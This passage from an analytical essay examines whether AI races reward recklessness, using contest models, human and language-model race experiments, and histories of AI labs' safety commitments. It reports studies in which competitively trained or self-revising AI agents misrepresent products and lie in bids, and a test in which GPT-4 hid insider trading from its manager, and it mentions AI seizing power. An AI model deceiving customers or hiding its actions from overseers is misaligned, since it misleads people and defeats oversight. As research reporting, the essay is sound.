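In this case, racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If speed did not affect who won the prize, labs choosing for themselves would take 55 months and run a 12 percent risk, so removing the contest closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk. That share depends on the order of the calculation. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest accounts for only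 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These percentages rest on assumptions, not on measurements of the real AI industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and chose κ so that the model's labs would do the same. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race.

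It also shows how labs can undo part of a safety measure by adapting to it. Suppose every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

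In Gan's model, too, the race can filter out a careful lab. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would then finish about four years after its rivals and have little more than a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

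### When unsafe strategies spread by imitation

Han and co-authors drop the assumption that teams calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them to develop faster, and they copy strategies that do well. Some teams start out safe but abandon precautions when they notice that a rival has done so. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the basic game as a series of development rounds between two teams. Both earn something from intermediate products in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize.

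*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for one version of this game, from which we can work out when unsafe play spreads. Let p be the risk that an unsafe team, one that never takes precautions, suffers a disaster. Two safe teams earn 59 each. An unsafe team earns 121.6(1 − p) against a safe one, which earns 5.4. Two unsafe teams earn 68(1 − p) each.

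In a population of safe teams, a single unsafe team does better than the rest if 121.6(1 − p) is more than 59, which means the risk, p, is below 0.515. In an unsafe population, a single safe team does better only if 5.4 is more than 68(1 − p), which means p is above 0.921. Unsafe play therefore takes over from any starting point if the risk is below about 52 percent, and safe play does so if it is above about 92 percent. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on how common each strategy is at the start. At a risk of 70 percent, for example, unsafe play spreads only if more than about 60 percent of teams already practise it.

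The safe team's payoff stays at 5.4 as p rises because, in this version, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Unsafe play can spread even under that assumption. If a disaster also destroyed what the safe team had, playing safe among unsafe teams would be even less attractive.

The mathematics is the same whether an unsafe strategy becomes more common because careful companies copy it or because they go bankrupt and leave the market to careless ones.

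### Two filters

A team that wins the race still has to avoid a disaster before it can found a singleton, which favours careful teams. Suppose that reckless teams win 70 percent of races and then avoid disaster half the time, while careful teams win 30 percent and avoid it 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 races, a reckless team founds a singleton in 35 and a careful team in 27. Reckless teams still make up 56 percent of the winners that avoid disaster, down from 70 percent of all winners.

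Reckless teams win 7 races for every 3 that careful teams win. Careful teams would therefore outnumber reckless ones among the winners that avoid disaster only if reckless winners were less than three sevenths as likely to avoid it. If careful winners have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance for reckless winners would have to be below about 39 percent.

The remaining 38 races end in disaster. If the disaster kills everyone or ruins the winner, the race produces no singleton. But if the disaster is an AI seizing power, those 38 races also produce a singleton, one with the AI's values. Reckless teams would be responsible for 35 of them, and a careful team would end up in power in only 27 of the 100 races.

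## Do winner-take-all contests favour gamblers and the overconfident?

In most of the models so far, cutting safety is certain to make a team faster, but research is rarely so predictable. A team can also try to win by choosing a method that will probably fail but would put it far ahead if it worked. If such gambles help teams win, the winners may be people who gamble out of habit or overrate their chances, and either trait could be dangerous in the founder of a singleton.

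In a hypothetical contest, ten teams compete for a single prize, which goes to the highest score. Five cautious teams score 5 for certain. Five bold teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of scoring 10 and otherwise score 0. A bold team scores only 2 on average, but a cautious team can win only if all five bold teams fail, which has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. A bold team wins the other 67 percent of the time. Only the highest score matters, so the bold teams that score 0 don't reduce the chance that another bold team wins.

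The table shows how the chances change with the number of bold teams among the ten, assuming teams with equal scores draw lots.

| Bold teams | Chance that a bold team wins | Chance for each bold team | Chance for each cautious team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 49% | 16% | 7% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 7% |
| 8 | 83% | 10% | 8% |
| 9 | 87% | 10% | 13% |

Boldness becomes less useful as more teams adopt it. If nine teams are bold and one is cautious, the cautious team does better than any of the bold ones, because it wins whenever they all fail.

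The size of the field matters even more. If n equally good teams are all cautious, each wins with probability 1/n, so a gamble helps a team only if it raises that team's chance above 1/n. A gamble with a 20 percent chance of winning raises a team's chance from 10 to 20 percent in a field of ten, makes no difference in a field of five, and cuts it from 50 to 20 percent in a field of two.

### When does risk-taking spread?

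In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found that winner-take-all contests such as patent races eliminate everyone but risk-takers only under certain conditions. Economists had long assumed that such contests would have this effect. In the model, players inherit a choice of gamble from their parents and meet in random groups each generation. The player with the best outcome in each group leaves all the group's offspring.

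In groups of two, the riskier gamble does not always spread. For example, suppose three gambles each pay 1 on average. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and otherwise nothing, so it beats the first in two contests out of three. The third, which is the riskiest, pays 2.5 one third of the time and otherwise 0.25, so it loses to the first in two contests out of three. In large groups, the winner nearly always has a very high score, so the gamble with the better chance of a score at the very top of the range spreads. Dekel and Scotchmer call this property tail dominance.

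A race for a decisive strategic advantage is closer to a single contest among everyone than to many small ones, and the results are weaker for a single contest. Suppose one type of player scores 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, while another scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. When many small groups compete, the first type takes over because it does better whenever nobody scores 2. In a single large contest, somebody almost always scores 2, so over many generations the two types win about equally often. Such a contest would do little to remove teams whose failures are especially bad. A type is sure to dominate only if it can reach scores that the other cannot.

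In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model a contest in which researchers choose how risky a project to pursue. Riskier projects produce more valuable results if they succeed. If all researchers choose the same level of risk, one can gain by taking slightly more, since a success would then beat all the others. When there are very many contestants, researchers stop adding risk once a project's chance of success equals the share of researchers who can win. If a quarter of them can win prizes, everyone chooses projects that fail three times out of four. When there are few contestants, some still choose safer projects, hoping that enough of their rivals will fail.

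A good consolation prize also encourages people to play safe. In a version with a large field of researchers, a quarter can win top rewards, and anyone can settle for an ordinary reward instead. Half the researchers play safe if the top reward is worth twice the ordinary one, and none do once it is worth four times as much.

### Contests of effort

Many economic models use a smoother rule than "highest score wins". In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant who spends x₁ against a rival's x₂ wins with probability

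x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r),

where r measures how strongly spending affects the result. A contestant who outspends a rival three to one wins 75 percent of the time if r is 1 and 90 percent if r is 2. The rule itself supplies the luck, so contestants choose only how much to spend. Their attitude to risk still matters, because the loser does not get the money back.

March and Sahm (2018), in *Contests as selection mechanisms*, analysed a winner-take-all contest between two players. Greater risk aversion lowers a player's chance of winning, unless that player already has a large enough advantage. If the prize is large enough, a less able but less risk-averse player can win at least as often as a more able, more risk-averse one. A laboratory experiment confirmed both predictions.

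Caution fares better in other work on contests of this type. Dekel and Scotchmer cite a model by Karl Wärneryd in which contestants use up the value of the prize fighting over it, so many attitudes to risk can survive. In the unusual case where only one survives, it is the one closest to risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble by its average payoff alone. So a contest of effort may eliminate timid players without favouring those who like risk for its own sake.

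### How gambling lets weaker contestants win

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) shows that a larger or stronger field may not produce a better winner. In its model, contestants are either able or less able, and each can play safe or gamble. If everyone plays safe, able contestants beat less able ones. A gamble gives either the best possible score or the worst, and able contestants are somewhat more likely to get the best score.

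In one of their examples, half of all potential contestants are able, and a gamble succeeds 25 percent of the time for an able contestant and 20 percent for a less able one. With two contestants, both play safe, and an able one wins 75 percent of the time. Adding a third makes the less able contestants gamble, because playing safe would now win only if both rivals were also less able. An able contestant then wins about 67 percent of the time. (The paper gives 48.5 percent, but its formula omits some combinations of contestants, and the chances given elsewhere in its proofs add up to 66.5 percent.) With an unlimited number of contestants, everyone gambles, and an able one wins 56 percent of the time.

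A stronger field can have the same effect. If the share of able people in the two-person contest rises from 50 to 60 percent, the less able start to gamble, and the chance of an able winner falls from 75 to 74.4 percent. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) argues that large rewards and long odds encourage competitors, especially weaker ones, to take risks, which makes the selection less accurate.

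This partly supports the objection from the race and partly weakens it. When contestants gamble, luck decides more of the outcome, so the contest selects less strongly for every trait except willingness to gamble. It selects less for competence, which people would want in a singleton, but also less for any ruthlessness that would have helped in a steadier contest.

### Why overconfidence can pay

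People may also take large risks because they underestimate them. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models how such a mistaken belief could survive competition with accurate ones. In the model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it and loses nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the more capable one takes the resource. Each claims the resource if they believe they are more capable than their rival. They misjudge their rival's capability by a random error, and overconfident individuals also overrate their own.

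Consider someone who would lose a fight. Claiming the resource gains r if the rival holds back and costs c if the rival does not. If the rival holds back with probability q, claiming is worthwhile on average when

qr > (1 − q)c, or q > c/(r + c).

If the prize is worth three times the cost of a fight, a 25 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify claiming it. If the prize is worth only a third of the cost, the chance has to be above 75 percent. Overconfident individuals make many such claims without doing this calculation, and they seldom walk away from fights they would have won.

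When errors about rivals follow a normal distribution, a population becomes overconfident if r/c is above roughly 0.7 and underconfident if it is below. Accurate self-assessment is stable only at the threshold. In a simpler version where every error is the same size, overconfidence is the only stable outcome when r/c is above 1.5, and below that level underconfident or unbiased individuals can also persist. If fighting harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the 0.7 threshold falls to about 0.45. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes either bias larger. Without any uncertainty there would be no fights, because the weaker side would always give way.

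The race to found a singleton seems to meet these conditions, since the prize is enormous and nobody has experience of such a contest. A catastrophe could reverse the result by raising c, but until one happens, overconfident companies suffer only ordinary losses, such as wasted money and failed products, which are small beside the prize. The main weakness of the comparison is that Johnson and Fowler's result describes where a population ends up after many rounds of reproduction or imitation, and a single race may not last that long.

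Companies also hold contests when they choose leaders. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, model a board that promotes one of several managers to chief executive. In their model, an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to get the job, even if the board cares only about the value of the firm. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* explains that overconfident managers underestimate the risks they take, and so sometimes achieve the highest payoff without meaning to gamble. It also finds a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives in innovative industries. This fits the model, although such industries might also attract confident people or increase their confidence.

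In Goel and Thakor's model, promoting an overconfident manager to chief executive can benefit the firm, because some overconfidence offsets a chief executive's aversion to risk and raises the firm's value. Too much lowers it, and the board fires chief executives who are excessively overconfident or timid. A company that had become a singleton might have nobody who could fire its leader. Founders are a different case because no board promoted them, though they had to persuade investors to back them.

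### What an extreme success reveals

A race ends with one spectacular success, and observers tend to credit the winner with unusual skill. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When extreme luck was much more common and each firm kept its initial luck, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to 50 percent. Surviving many periods required an extreme performance, which extreme luck could produce with or without skill. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily even if extremes were common.

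Early luck could have a lasting effect in AI if, for instance, a chance discovery brought in money and researchers that led to further discoveries. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a more general case, in which two equal rivals gain and lose ground purely at random for ten periods. The most likely outcome is that one of them leads in all ten, which happens about 35 percent of the time. Each leads in exactly five periods only about 6 percent of the time. A long lead is therefore weak evidence that the leader differs from its rivals in ability or ruthlessness.

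Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are occasionally right. Suppose ten out of a hundred forecasters each predict a boom every other year, whatever the evidence. When a boom comes, about five of them will have predicted it. If only three of the other ninety also predicted it, about five of the eight correct predictions came from people who were guessing.

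Denrell and Fang support the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. One economist in the survey correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the previous two periods. This is a single case and serves mostly as an illustration. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that firms may promote managers for a series of overconfident predictions. Investors could likewise give the most money to whichever AI company made the most extreme bet that happened to succeed.

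### Do AI companies resemble these contestants?

If only three or four companies can still win, long shots are usually bad bets. With four companies level, a gamble would need more than a 25 percent chance of beating the other three to be worthwhile. Companies are seldom level, though. One with a 5 percent chance of winning without gambling gains from any gamble with better odds than that, while a clear favourite has good reason not to gamble. Roussel and colleagues' laggard, which keeps racing while the leader pauses, is in the same position as the weaker company. Most of this boldness would be adaptation to being behind, since a favourite that lost its lead would start to gamble too.

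AI companies also have to stay in business long enough to win. Suppose that the ten teams in the opening example compete twice, that a team scoring 0 the first time goes bankrupt, and that the highest score in the second contest wins. A bold team now has to succeed twice, which has a 4 percent chance, and the chance that one of the five bold teams wins falls from 67 percent to 18 percent. Denrell and colleagues mention earlier research that similarly found that selection removes practices whose performance varies a lot, even if their average is high. Bankruptcy removes fewer bold companies if investors keep funding them after failed projects.

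How well contestants know each other matters too. Companies can test their rivals' released models, which should reduce the kind of error that favours overconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model. They know much less about their rivals' unreleased systems, and perhaps even less about how dangerous the next generation of systems will be.

In nearly all of this work, the risk is that the contestant's own project will fail. Someone can take that kind of risk and still be careful not to harm others. A company might stake everything on an unproven design and test it thoroughly, while a rival uses a proven design and skips the tests. Suppose that 60 percent of the bold teams in the opening example are careless about others, compared with 40 percent of the cautious ones, so that half of the ten teams are careless. Because bold teams win 67 percent of the time, the chance of a careless winner is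 53 percent, only slightly more than the 50 percent chance if the winner were picked at random. Strong selection for boldness would make a careless winner much more likely only if the two traits were closely linked, and none of these studies measures that link.

Overconfidence leads more directly to carelessness, because people who overrate their own abilities may also overrate the safety of what they have built. Goel and Thakor's overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information, and safety tests are one way to produce it. Five companies might all refuse to release a system if they believe the risk of disaster is above 5 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent and their estimates vary, the company most likely to release first is the one that underestimates the risk most, although it cares about safety as much as the others do. If nothing goes wrong, which happens nine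 times out of ten, its leaders may conclude that their judgement was better than their rivals'.

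## How do people and AI systems behave when they are put in a race?

The race models predict what teams would do if they calculated their best move or copied whoever did best. Researchers have recently begun to test these predictions by putting people and AI systems in simple races.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online to race imaginary companies against each other. In every round, a Safe choice moved a player's company forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, they earned 2.4 and 0.6 units respectively. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine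 rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner then risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

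Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under each of the other caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent one, and that a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People under the 10 percent cap chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was not significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and the pairing of players.

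The cap may have mattered so little because a lead of half a step is enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent risk, even under the 90 percent cap. A player who makes that one choice can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. Under the 60 percent cap the player can expect 103, so the temptation is almost the same. But if both players always choose Unsafe under the 90 percent cap, each can expect only about 7.

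The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Position in the race mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. After a player's own Unsafe move, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another. Together, the predictors explained very little of the variation between choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0.2 already indicates an excellent fit). The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh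 test.

The results also count against the precise thresholds in models where strategies spread by imitation. If a strategy's success fairly strongly affects whether others copy it, the study's own model of this game predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time under the three caps. The model fit the data best when success had very little effect on copying. The test is limited because each participant ran only one race and could not learn from earlier results.

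People in the experiment adapted to what their rivals did, and the race also rewarded reckless conduct. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculated from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee some gap, because the player with more Unsafe choices always finishes ahead. But the correlation between people's taste for risk and their Unsafe play was almost exactly zero, so this race did not select for people who like risk.

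### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game, with the same prize of 100 and rule that only the winner could suffer a setback. Each model ran 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 (33 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and GPT-5-nano (17 percent) chose it less often, and the three Gemini models chose it more often (73 to 83 percent).

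People differed from one another much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. It almost always played Unsafe when the cap was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to the level of risk far more than people did. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of Claude Sonnet 5, as it did for people, while the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

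Differences this large would matter if companies let such models make their decisions. Over nine rounds, a model that chose Unsafe 83 percent of the time would advance 12.7 steps, and one that chose it 17 percent of the time would advance 9.8. The more reckless model would nearly always win if both behaved as they did against copies of themselves. If every company used the same model, the race would have no differences between models to select on, and that model's habits would set the level of risk for all of them.

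A company could also change its model's behaviour with one sentence in the prompt. When the prompt described the company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very risk-averse, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models themselves stayed the same, so they were adapting their behaviour to the instructions.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither became steadily more reckless as rivals were added, although Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict more risk-taking with more rivals. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

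Some models may not follow the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time.

### Training a model on what wins

The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, did not change during these races. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used the results of competition to train the models. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose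 between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models usually won more often and misled more often. The table shows the percentage of messages an AI judge flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Message and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
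|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Campaign statements: populism | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media posts: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media posts: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 189 percent increase in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. The training did not reward falsehood as such, and the prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. In one example, a model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

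However, deception and success did not always rise together. Under the first training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half while its win rate barely moved. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with their untrained versions. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from competition. When they used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. The commercial gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

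Later work on bargaining found similar results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained to bargain for their own gain became stronger and less honest, whether they played buyer or seller, although they were not rewarded for deceiving anyone. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its deception rate started at 21 percent, and was 23 to 25 percent after training for business goals and 17 to 18 percent after training for honesty. The paper treats these differences as suggestive. They also indicate that whoever controls the training can make a model more or less deceptive.

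These experiments retrain the model, so its new behavior carries over to later tasks of the same kind even after the competition ends, whereas deception caused by a prompt can stop when the prompt changes. This doesn't show that the model values deception for its own sake. El and Zou tested each model on the kind of task it had trained for, so their results also don't show whether its broader goals changed, as they sometimes do after narrow training.

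### Agents that revise their instructions, and agents that are replaced

Competition can also change an agent by changing its standing instructions, while the underlying model stays fixed. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a market in which pairs of AI agents bid for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of what it could really deliver. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who knew the truth. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

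When the agents had no instructions about whether they could lie, this single revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6 to 48 percent and the share of its turns containing a false claim from 64 to 78 percent. Both figures rose for all six models. From the start, though, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84 percent or more of their sessions. Ying and colleagues also asked some agents to look for honest ways to win. Gemini then won every contract and made false claims in only about 40 percent of its turns, but by the auditor's count it made more false claims per session than before. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show how a truly honest bidder would have done. The client could not check a claim or refuse to deal with a known liar, so the agents faced no penalty for lying.

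According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), studies of AI agents in markets repeatedly find that the agents behave worse once honesty and profit diverge. Such results are weak evidence about a model's own goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about an older test in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid it from its manager. The prompt had supplied both the role and the goal. Ying and colleagues likewise gave their bidders the sole goal of being chosen, so the change they observed is adaptation in pursuit of an assigned goal.

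The simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues shows filtering most clearly, because its agents had no memory and could not adapt. In the version that charged for each token, eight of the ten runs ended with every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The surviving instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers removed agents at random instead, no run ended with only one founder's descendants.

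### Tournaments that cooperators win

Selection does not always favour aggression. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for a prisoner's dilemma repeated over 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In populations of twelve agents, those with higher payoffs reproduced more often until all the agents had the same attitude.

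When cooperative, neutral and aggressive attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral one did in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over at most 27 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if success had made no difference. Among the strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, aggressive ones did worse because cooperative ones soon retaliated. Aggressive strategies scored about 1.9 per round against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies scored 3 against each other.

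Cooperation was less secure when 10 percent of moves went wrong at random, since a mistake can look like an attack. When there were random errors and eight of the twelve starting agents were aggressive, the aggressive agents took over between 52 and 77 percent of the time. They would take over 67 percent of the time by chance alone, and they exceeded that in three of the twelve combinations, all with strategies written by Gemini models. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran seven tournaments of a different design, also found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative.

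The outcome also depends on the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), cooperative agents did well under simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, but a different type of agent dominated a more complicated game about collecting coins. In the simulated world of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared when all agents survived and competed for mates instead.

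Large anonymous groups are much worse for cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could copy the model and the attitude, selfish or collective, of more successful peers. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up poorer. In one of the games, each contribution to a common fund doubles in value and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular cheat. The leading AI companies are few and know each other by name, so they are more like the small groups.

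### From a £2 prize to a contest for the world

A short game can show that a mechanism is possible, or that it does not always operate, but it cannot measure how strong the mechanism would be in a contest for world power. People who risk a £2 prize on an Unsafe choice might be far more careful with their lives. They might also be more desperate to win if losing meant living under a rival's rule. Raising the prize to £200 would not show which effect is larger, because the participants' lives and freedom would still not be at stake.

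Like most of the contest models, the human experiment leaves out carelessness about others, because a setback hurt only the winner. Its rules also made Unsafe development faster. The results are therefore about how people respond when a race rewards neglecting safety, and they are not evidence that real AI development rewards it.

The experiments do support a point from Fudenberg and Koh's model, that racing is weak evidence of a reckless character. Ordinary people chose Unsafe more than half the time, and more often after a rival had chosen it. Their taste for risk made little difference. The experiments are closer to reality for AI agents that sell or bargain, because writing a sales pitch for a simulated customer is nearly the same task as writing one for a real customer.

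The cooperative tournaments are the hardest to extend to a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because they depend on a future in which victims can retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, exploiting a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the victim never cooperates again, the exploiter then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. With a probability p that each round is followed by another, cooperation pays only if

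2p / (1 − p) ≥ 2, which means p ≥ 0.5.

That condition holds until almost the end of the 1,000 rounds. But p is close to zero for a company whose next move would put it permanently beyond its rivals' reach.

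## What has happened to AI companies founded to make AI safe?

Laboratory games leave out investors, careers and years of pressure from rivals. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have faced all of these. Their founders said early on that they wanted powerful AI to be safe or good for humanity, and most of them set up boards, charters or policies to hold themselves to that aim. If racing makes companies less cautious, some of those safeguards should have weakened.

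### Four companies and their safeguards

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis has described its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Google ended those talks in 2021. In 2023, months after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In February 2025, Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited a global competition for AI leadership.

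OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google's DeepMind. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and help it instead. The founders also worried about each other. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that they had set out to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and should not adopt a structure that could make Musk the dictator.

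The nonprofit soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns in safety decisions. The nonprofit therefore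 still has legal control, but the events of 2023 suggest that this control is hard to use against a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered xAI and also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. xAI's stated goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and Musk argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. He later said he had long held back from building AI, but decided that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status within about a year, and in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. It is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. xAI's safeguards were the weakest of the five from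 the beginning, so it offers little evidence about how competition erodes strong ones.

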